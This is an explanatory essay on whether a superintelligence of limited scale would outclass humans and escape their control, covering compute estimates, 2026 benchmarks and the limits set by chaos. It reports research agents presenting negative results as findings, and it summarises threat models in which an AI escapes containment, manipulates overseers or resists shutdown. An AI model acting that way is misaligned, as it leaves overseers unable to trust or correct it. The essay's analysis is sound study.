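# Would a superintelligent AI of limited scale still outclass humans, and could humans keep control of it?

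## What is being claimed when people say that even a limited superintelligence would outclass us?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all important cognitive tasks. Many people who worry about it imagine a machine with almost no limits, one that thinks millions of times faster than a person and copies itself at will. A more modest claim is that even a superintelligence with fixed hardware, few copies and little contact with the physical world would outclass humans, and that humans would lose control of it.

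### What a superintelligence is, and what could limit it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition that is still useful in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social skill among those fields as well as creativity in science. Programs that beat every human at Go or predict the shapes of proteins fall well short of this, because each exceeds people in only one field. Bostrom also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". His definition leaves open how anyone would build a superintelligence and whether it would be conscious.

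Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a mind can be better, by speed, number or quality, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, which suits jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people do work that other animals cannot. It need only be at least as fast as a typical human mind, according to Pablo and Leo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Quality superintelligence*. The guide uses an online search to show how speed and number differ. Someone looking up a fact at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

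"Limited in scale" has no settled meaning. It can refer to at least five different limits:

- Hardware, meaning how many operations the system can perform per second and how much it can store. Bostrom put the human brain somewhere between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, so a limited machine might have the equivalent of one brain, or a thousand, and no more.
- Speed, meaning how much thinking the system gets done in an hour of outside time. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, by the guide's figures, but a single thought may take a great many operations, so the system as a whole could be far slower than its parts.
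- Copies. Software duplicates cheaply, yet every running copy takes up hardware.
- Data, meaning what the system has been able to read or observe. A brilliant mind with no measurements of a new virus has to wait until someone takes them.
- Physical reach, meaning the laboratories, factories, robots and people through which the system can act.

A system can be subject to one of these limits without the others. One might run as a million copies but have no direct control over physical equipment, while another might run as a single copy that controls a chemical plant. So anyone who calls a limited superintelligence safe or unsafe has to say which limit they mean. None of the five directly caps the quality of the system's thinking, which is what the modest version of the claim mostly rests on.

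According to the guide, however, Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. A fast mind could design a better one, for example. Only a system that can change its own circumstances could do this, and if it can buy or steal more hardware, it will not stay limited for long. A limited superintelligence is therefore one that physics, cost or people actually restrict to a finite amount of such resources.

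### The argument in four steps

Written out, the reasoning from "smarter" to "in control" goes like this:

1. A superintelligence of limited scale could still exceed humans by a wide margin.
2. That margin would win contests over things that matter, such as wealth, technology or political influence.
3. Winning such contests would let the system gain control, or keep control that people had already given it.
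4. Humans would therefore lose control.

The first three steps are empirical. Whether a limited system could far exceed people depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible, and on how much of that gap a modest machine could close. Even with ample headroom, a mind would not be all-knowing, because physics and logic limit everyone. A commenter on *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted both points but complained that the post conflated them.

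Whether the margin is enough to win a contest depends on how much intelligence matters in it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) thinks people overrate intelligence because it is only one factor in progress, which is a real challenge to step 2. He also calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. This objection does little to weaken Bostrom's definition, which is based on superiority field by field and doesn't require ranking minds on a single scale. As for step 3, the consequences of winning depend on what the winner still needs from the loser. A machine could win every trade on a stock exchange and still run on electricity that people can switch off.

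Step 4 does not follow from the other three alone. Winning would let the system take control, but it might not do so, just as many armies could remove the government they serve and never try. The argument needs another premise, either about the AI's goals or about what humans would let it do. AI systems could gain control through a takeover, against the will of the humans who held it, or through a handover, in which control passes to them without violence, either by deliberate choice or through a long drift that nobody decided on.

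Both can end in disempowerment, which is humanity's loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people survive or prosper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic means of getting it back. A society in which machines did most of the work would not meet that test if people could still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, uses the word much more narrowly, for a single user whose picture of reality or value judgements become distorted in a chat. That is a different phenomenon, and findings about it don't apply to humanity as a whole.

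"Control" can also mean different things. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes control over AI systems from control over the things people care about, and allows that humanity might keep the second without directly controlling the AI. Someone could therefore accept that nobody will control a superintelligence and still deny that humanity will lose control of its future.

### Power to do things and power over people

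In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power, and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. He focuses on takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and leaves aside cases where a group of humans uses AI to seize power or where the world becomes too complex for people to steer.

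Bales's answer depends on an ambiguity in the word "power". "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. A researcher who cures cancer gains it by becoming wealthy, and the patients gain some by recovering. "Power over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach has it because he decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players consent and benefit, so nobody would call them disempowered. Bales uses "domination" for illegitimate power over someone. He follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that the ability to interfere is enough for domination, even if the powerful party never uses it.

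Domination always has a loser, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, computing and energy help with almost any goal, and this reason concerns power to do things. The quick argument is that AI will gain power, that one party's gain is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose. Bales shows that this argument is invalid, because "power" means power to do things in the first premise and domination in the second.

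He then finds two ways to repair it. An AI might want power over people as a means of using their labour, or of stopping them from switching it off or building a rival. Or it might harm people by acquiring resources they need, without giving them orders. Besides domination, he describes two ways in which people could end up worse off. In "incapacitation" they lose the capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, meaningful work and relationships. In "disenfranchisement" humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. Disenfranchisement can happen without incapacitation. Humans might keep most of the Earth's resources and flourish while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, in which humans have no say.

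How bad things get depends heavily on what Bales calls the scope of an AI's goals. A trading system whose goal is to advise on one trade within the next minute has little use for world domination. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might find even small human interference worth suppressing. He ends with ten claims that carry most of the weight, nearly all of them about facts that nobody yet knows:

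- On goals: some AI systems will be goal-driven, some of those goals will be broad in scope, humans will lack the control needed to make the goals good for people, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power.
- On capacity: some goal-driven systems will be much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, such systems will outnumber humans, and humans will voluntarily hand them substantial power.
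- On circumstances: there is a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to gain power over people and still weak enough to want their labour or fear their resistance; force works better for the AI than peaceful cooperation; and the AI gathers resources in settings where its gain disempowers others.

Bales thinks radical disempowerment could happen even if some of these claims are false, and that the truth of all of them would not make it certain. For example, an AI taking resources could harm people even if no Goldilocks zone exists. He considers the arguments so far speculative and the matter unsettled, but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

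Two of the ten claims matter especially here. The first, that humans will voluntarily hand over power, appears in an argument about *takeover*. The violent and peaceful scenarios are therefore less separate than they look, because people may give a system the power it uses to seize the rest. The second claim concerns the Goldilocks zone. Limits of scale make some of Bales's conditions harder to meet, since a system with few copies will not outnumber humanity. But a system without enough hardware or physical labour of its own would need human workers and have something to fear from human interference. Judged by that condition alone, a limited superintelligence could be more worrying than an unlimited one, which might not need people's labour or have reason to fear them.

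### Who accepts which step

The people who think the gap makes control impossible accept the whole argument. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' public statements and call this position the extinction doctrine, although it includes outcomes in which humans survive without power. Its supporters expect a superintelligence to evade any attempt to contain it, by escaping onto other hardware or by manipulating the people in charge. They also describe a slower route, in which organisations come to rely on AI until humanity has lost control by "gradually handing it over", in the words of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Some of them expect a superintelligence to surpass the combined intelligence of humanity soon after it appears. An argument based on that expectation does not necessarily apply to a system of limited scale.

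Others accept that a superintelligence would win the contests that matter but reject the conclusion that humanity as a whole would lose control, because they expect a technical solution to arrive in time. They think the builders of the first superintelligence would keep it under control and use it to overpower every rival, a view Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine.

Another group expects AI to remain a tool, though a very productive one. The study calls this view the "replacement doctrine", by which it means only that AI replaces people at work, within an economy and a system of states much like today's. Some in this group, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, expect slow progress. Others expect nearly all jobs to disappear but think humans will still take part in the economy as owners and consumers. LeCun's reasons bear directly on step 3. He expects breakthroughs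 to spread quickly through the industry, so that no one keeps a decisive lead, and he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail.

A last camp expects AI to succeed humanity and may welcome it. This camp has no separate doctrine in the study. Unlike the others, its members can accept every step of the argument and deny only that the outcome is bad. The view deserves to be taken seriously. Bales allows that it might be just for AI systems to have most of the influence in a mixed society where they had moral status and outnumbered people. But he adds that this would not make such a society desirable while people are still deciding whether to create the systems.

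The camps disagree mostly about predictions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which they clashed. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, while 19% concerned current facts and 11% concerned values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether there would be a second chance after a failure. The percentages are rough, because the guests of one podcast are a narrow sample and language models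 sorted the disagreements as well as extracting the arguments. They are also of little use for understanding the camp that would welcome succession, which disagrees with everyone else about values.

### Whether "superhuman" measures the right thing

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the term "superhuman AI". Bengio defines it as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and she asks what counts as a task, since playing with your child isn't a problem with an efficient solution. OpenAI's charter is narrower, defining artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work. Vallor also argues that "superhuman" means human but more so, which is why nobody calls cheetahs superhuman for outrunning us. When she raised this objection with Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked whether she didn't think her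 brain was a machine. Vallor worries that people who accept the label come to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines for performing tasks.

Vallor is right that "outclass" easily shifts from meaning better performance to meaning greater worth. Bostrom's definition is better than the ones she criticises because it includes wisdom and social skill, though it too would count a system with no inner life as superintelligent. But the four steps require only that the machine beat humans in certain contests, not that it be *more than human*. She herself accepts that putting powerful and unreliable AI into defence systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous, and that we urgently need to govern these systems better.

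Her objection is stronger against people who would welcome machines replacing humanity. If a machine can outperform people at every measurable task and still feel nothing, its superior performance is a poor reason to think nothing would be lost if it replaced them.

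## How far above human ability could a system with limited hardware reach?

The human brain evolved under constraints that have little to do with the limits of thought, such as the size of the birth canal and the supply of food. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence would lead to human extinction. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online resources, argues that the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences. Some of these advantages are certain, but others are conjecture.

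### Five limits on brains

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, while a computer can fill a building. How much the extra size would improve a computer's abilities is less clear. Human brains are roughly three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that size helps. But elephants have bigger brains than people, and among people brain size predicts test scores only weakly.

The brain also runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptops, while the largest data centres can draw around a billion watts. That difference in power is certain, but it is a poor guide to how much more thinking the data centre does.

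Nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second at best, while light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second. The book's online resources give a rough calculation based on the ten-million-fold speed gap between electronic parts and neurons. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one nerve impulse, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. The calculation illustrates what physics permits and is not a forecast, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Electronic parts are certainly faster, but it is uncertain how much of that speed a whole mind could keep.

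An AI system's surest advantage over humans is that it can be copied, and every copy starts with everything the original learned in training. A surgeon takes decades to train, and her skill is lost when she dies. Kimi K2.6, one of the most capable models that anyone can download, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

The least certain advantage is that copies could directly share what each one learns after being copied, whereas people have to teach one another through speech and writing. Copies of a model have the same internal structure, so engineers can retrain the model on what one copy did and distribute the result to all of them. But today's systems learn little permanently while they work, and merging what thousands of copies have learned separately, without losing some of it, is harder than copying a file.

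Nothing on this list proves that a machine can think *better* than the best human. But people vary a great deal in ability even though their brains are nearly the same size and use nearly the same amount of power, so there must be ways to improve a mind without a larger brain or more power.

### One data centre, counted in brains

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks a site shared by Amazon and Anthropic in New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, at about 946. These figures are for capacity rather than actual use, and about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2's capacity would power about 47 million human brains at 20 watts each.

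That does not make Colossus 2 the equal of 47 million people, because a chip spends much of its time and energy fetching numbers from memory, while a brain stores its memories in the same tissue that does the thinking. Counting operations gives a lower figure, between 22,000 and 22 million brains. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's peak at 2.2 × 10^21 simple operations per second, and Bostrom gave a range of 10^14 to 10^17 for the brain.

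A limit on hardware doesn't hold a system's ability at a fixed level, because ability also depends on software. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

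A better way to count copies is to start from how much text such hardware can produce. Language models read and write in tokens, units of about three-quarters of a word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could run Kimi K2.6, and corrected the estimates against 111 real test runs. It found that a rack could produce about 400,000 tokens per second across all its users if each request contained 8,000 tokens to read. Longer requests slow the rack down, because it consults its stored record of the whole request before writing each new token. The estimated total for the world's 48,000 such racks at the end of 2025 ranged from 20 billion tokens per second with short requests to 500 million with long ones.

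Colossus 2 has about 440,000 of these chips, enough for about 6,100 racks, or 13% of that total. If each copy writes 35 tokens per second, the lowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept, the site could run between 1.8 million and 73 million copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares a copy of an AI model with a person in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that took a human an hour, which was between 100,000 and 1 million. The table combines these figures into low, middle and high cases.

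| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material in each request (tokens) | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Output of the whole site (tokens per second) | 64 million | 760 million | 2.55 billion |
| Copies running at once | 1.8 million | 22 million | 73 million |
| Tokens to do one human hour of work | 1 million | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Speed of each copy against a person | one-eighth | 1.3 times | 4 times |
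| Equivalent number of people at work | 230,000 | 27 million | 300 million |

The high case is about 1,300 times the low one, so no single number deserves much weight. The power consumed per human equivalent ranges from about 3 watts, well below what a brain uses, to about 4 kilowatts. Epoch AI's own estimate for OpenAI's hardware in 2025 was similarly uncertain, with a median of 7 million workers and a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. All these figures apply only to work that the model can do. They also leave out that machines can work 24 hours a day, which would triple their output relative to someone who works eight.

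Most importantly, the table counts copies of an ordinary 2026 model. A superintelligence might be much larger or need to think for much longer, so the same hardware might run fewer copies. If it needed a hundred times as much computing per token, the low case would fall to about 18,000 copies doing the work of 2,300 people.

Speed is also limited, because Epoch AI's calibration implies a delay of about 5 milliseconds for each step, or at most 200 steps a second for one copy. Output roughly triples with a common technique in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. One copy could then write about 600 tokens a second, some 70 times the pace of human thought, though each rack would have to serve fewer copies. This is far below 10,000 times, but the shortfall comes from the design of current models and chips, and other designs could reduce it.

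The *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects something close to this ceiling. In it, a leading company at the end of 2027 uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Multiplying copies by speed gives the thinking time of 50 million people, which is within the table's range.

Real deployments are much smaller. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports, from Anthropic's figures, that around 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) were running at any one time in August 2026 on the internal platform the company's researchers use most. Even in the low case, Colossus 2 could run sixty times as many copies. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since one agent may start several helpers or spend an hour waiting for a program to finish, and Anthropic's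 models may well be larger than Kimi K2.6. The platform is also only part of what the company runs. Still, confining a system to one data centre would not limit the number of copies much.

### How good the copies were in late 2026

By late 2026 the best models had solved mathematical problems that no human had. OpenAI announced in August that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems. The company said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. None of the solutions had been peer reviewed at the time, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, but the mathematician Thomas Bloom called them "big news". Bloom, who maintains the online catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, had criticised an earlier OpenAI claim in October 2025 as a "dramatic misrepresentation" because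 the model had only found solutions already in print.

Epoch AI then ran a more controlled test. Bloom picked 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he thought both significant and difficult. Epoch AI let every model try each problem once, for no more than 72 hours and at a cost of up to $300. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other leading models solved none. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture with a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218.

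A score of 3% is above the best human score on those problems, which was zero by construction. Each solution is evidence that mathematics leaves room to surpass what humans have done, and that a machine has used some of that room. The test was also harder than ordinary research because it required proofs in Lean. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

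ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a player learns unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, by counting the actions needed to solve them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels. It used supporting software from OpenAI, which helped it score 99.9% overall. It scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the test's organisers use to compare models.

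Results are much worse where no automatic check exists. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

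Both authors rejected the agents' write-ups, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though most of the researchers' collaborators had expected them to fail at this work. They also proposed hypotheses much like the ones the human authors had started with. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them within ten hours and wrote up the negative results as if they were findings. One agent had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

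Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, produced nearly all the same faults, so they were probably not specific to one model. But both models were out of date by November, and the researchers planned to repeat the test on newer ones.

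Newer results point the same way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extended its tests to more open-ended work in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks with clear success criteria.

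The research firm SemiAnalysis tested AI models on long assignments in eleven fields it considers especially valuable, including chip design, finance and law. The best model completed 12% of the assignments, as Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported in *GDPx*. Every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some of the other scores by blocking work in biology and cybersecurity, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the benchmark. A low score doesn't show that a model is worse than human experts unless experts have attempted the same tasks under the same eight-hour limit.

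Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR measurement in which Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares such projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google about the work that AI actually does there. Naam argues that the real tasks models completed reliably were far shorter, and that they lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. Everyday work is messier than a benchmark, so the 16-hour figure shouldn't be read as two days of a professional's job.

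The models of late 2026 outperformed the best humans on some problems whose answers a computer can check, but were worse than ordinary researchers at deciding what was worth doing. They were therefore not superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in practically every field.

### Do many fast copies amount to a better mind?

A fixed data centre can be used to run an AI faster, run more copies of it, or improve the quality of its thinking. Speed and the number of copies are easy to calculate from the hardware, and they can sometimes substitute for quality.

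If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand copies making one attempt each have a 63% chance of at least one success. When *p* is zero because the problem needs an idea that this kind of mind never has, adding copies doesn't help. A success is also useful only if somebody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

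Mathematics is the most favourable case, because Lean can identify correct proofs automatically. Epoch AI made further attempts at the Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra, using bigger budgets and varied set-ups. The total number of solved problems rose from two to five, and the total cost rose from about $20,000 to over $220,000. One of the newly solved problems was solved in two of four attempts, and the other two in one of three attempts each, so repetition clearly helped. But 172 attempts across most of the remaining problems produced no solutions. By a standard rule of thumb, that many failures are compatible with an average success rate anywhere from zero to about 2%. A few hundred more copies per problem would probably find more proofs if the rate is 2%, but none if it is zero.

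A different model, which OpenAI had not released, did find more solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them by the over 700 proofs from that model that OpenAI published. This suggests that better reasoning helps more than extra attempts, although OpenAI may have spent far more on each problem than Epoch AI did.

Extra copies help less where nothing like Lean exists. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could send their drafts to another copy of the model for review. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design. The reviewer listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar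 weight. Kirgis and colleagues see some hope in this, since a reliable reviewer could help train better researchers. But they had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewer recognised quality or rejected everything.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same training and so tend to share its blind spots. A thousand human researchers disagree about which approach looks promising, so some may pursue a good idea that others drop. If a thousand copies all give up on that idea after a quick test, the extra copies have not improved the chance of success.

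The need to coordinate also limits the gain from running many copies. Copies have to divide the work, pass on results and notice when two of them are doing the same thing, and some steps have to wait for others. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *s* of a job cannot be split up, *N* workers finish it at most 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times faster than one. If a tenth of the job has to happen in sequence, even a million copies are less than ten times faster than one. Faster thinking helps more than extra copies with such work because it also shortens the sequential part, but it does not speed up a chemical reaction or the wait for a person's signature.

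Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model Claude writes more of the company's software, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. In AI research, copies of an AI system must also share chips with their own experiments, which is especially difficult for a system confined to one data centre.

Estimates of the overall loss differ widely. Anthropic found that a new model had made its staff about four times as productive, but thought the gain would have to be roughly ten times as large to double the pace of progress by this route. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that making researchers work about five times faster would be enough. Both figures are judgements, and both imply that much of the extra labour does not translate into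 faster progress.

METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 provides some evidence of the total effect. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI's own work, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Progress only about doubled even though Anthropic's 30,000 agents were three times the combined staff of all the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI had put at around 10,000 the year before. These agents still needed human direction, so a more independent system might lose less to coordination. METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the published analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

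## What would stay out of reach however intelligent the system was?

More chips or better software might clear the bottlenecks at Anthropic. Other limits come from the task itself and would hold back any mind, however intelligent. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts describe two kinds of task on which a superintelligence could do little better than people. Some are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. A careful child never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the best a superintelligence could do against her is draw. Others are so hard that no person or machine could do them well, such as predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon three months from now.

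### Why long-range prediction fails

The weather is chaotic, meaning small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of it grow exponentially. Computer forecasts work well for a few days. After about ten days, according to Heninger and Johnson, they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how fast such errors grow in a simplified pinball machine. A ball rolls without friction between three round discs, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and separated from the others by a gap *L* of 5 cm. Suppose the ball hits a disc slightly to one side of the expected spot. Because the disc is curved, the surface there faces a slightly different way, and the bounce doubles the difference in angle. The ball then travels at least 5 cm along the wrong line, so by the next disc the error has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*,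 which is 5.

After *N* bounces the error is therefore at least 5^*N* times its initial size. An initial error of one ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm in 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss the disc.

Measuring more precisely helps very little. Someone who can measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Atomic precision is a million times finer and adds about nine more. Heninger treats the width of an atom as the best precision anyone could achieve. Quantum mechanics probably allows better precision for something as heavy as a steel ball, but even a billionfold improvement would add only about another 13 bounces.

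Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can say how warm London will be at noon on 1 July ten years from now, but it will almost certainly be warmer than on 1 January. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems even the averages shift unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but it couldn't recover the details lost to chaos.

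Searching through combinations has a similar limit. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, an essay that collects such limits, Raye notes that the number of possible plans or schedules often grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A hundred yes-or-no choices have about 10^30 combinations. If Colossus 2 could check one combination with each operation, it would need about 18 years to check them all. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only 110 choices in the same time. But clever methods often find a good answer without checking every combination, and a superintelligence would presumably have better methods than we do.

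### Steering without predicting

Expert pinball players, as Heninger describes them, keep the ball away from the discs, where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on a flipper, aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat the shot. So Heninger is wrong to conclude that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* repeats a claim that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. If that is even roughly true, chaos hardly limits the score.

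An agent can also control the chaotic part if it can act often enough. Suppose it can nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of the planned path after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next disc, the agent corrects it, and the ball can go on bouncing this way indefinitely. Another commenter gives the example of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds extremely hot gas in a magnetic field. The gas is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast, fairly simple control systems hold it in place. Speed can make up for poor prediction, which would help an AI that runs on fast electronics.

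But in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter notes that a chaotic system stops doing what the controller wants once the connection between them breaks. A less intelligent party can also undo the controller's work by reacting faster. A system with few sensors and no way to act physically would therefore lose much of the benefit of steering.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts concedes on its wiki that people might still be controllable. Con artists can't predict a whole conversation either, but they watch how the victim reacts and adjust. Unpredictability protects people more when they can end the conversation, because a manipulator who needs constant feedback loses influence over them once they leave.

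### Why it would still need experiments

To steer events well, an agent has to know what causes what, and data alone can't always show that. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin have fewer heart attacks. The vitamin might protect the heart, early heart trouble might discourage people from taking it, or wealthier people might both buy more vitamins and have healthier hearts. Records that show only who took the vitamin and who had a heart attack can fit all three explanations equally well. A billion more records of the same kind would make the estimate of the link more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation was right. Giving the vitamin to people chosen at random would show whether it protects the heart, because neither wealth nor early illness would then affect who took it.

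The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have worked out which causal questions can be answered by observation and which require someone to intervene. Raye applies this to a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected. It would make no further progress on some questions until it could leave the room and intervene. Raye's essay is a survey and contains no new proofs, but the underlying result is standard.

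However, the result covers only some causal questions. Additional measurements, or a historical accident that works like an experiment, can sometimes replace a deliberate one. Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke. A better reasoner would spot more of these opportunities and waste fewer experiments, but it would still have to run some and wait for the results.

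This delay is part of why Kevin Kelly thinks people overrate intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He didn't think simulation could replace experiments either, because a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone has to check that the missing part didn't matter.

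### How much extra intelligence is worth

Economists ask how much one more worker adds when the number of machines stays the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants people to ask the same about intelligence. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024 about the benefits AI could bring, lists five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful:

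- Speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Predictability. Chaotic systems would defeat a powerful AI almost as soon as they defeat people.
- Human constraints, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
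- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

A slow step that nobody can shorten limits how much a project can speed up, by the same arithmetic that limits the gain from running many copies. Suppose a project takes ten months, eight spent thinking and two waiting for experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, the eight months shrink to about six hours but the two months remain, so the project goes only about five times faster.

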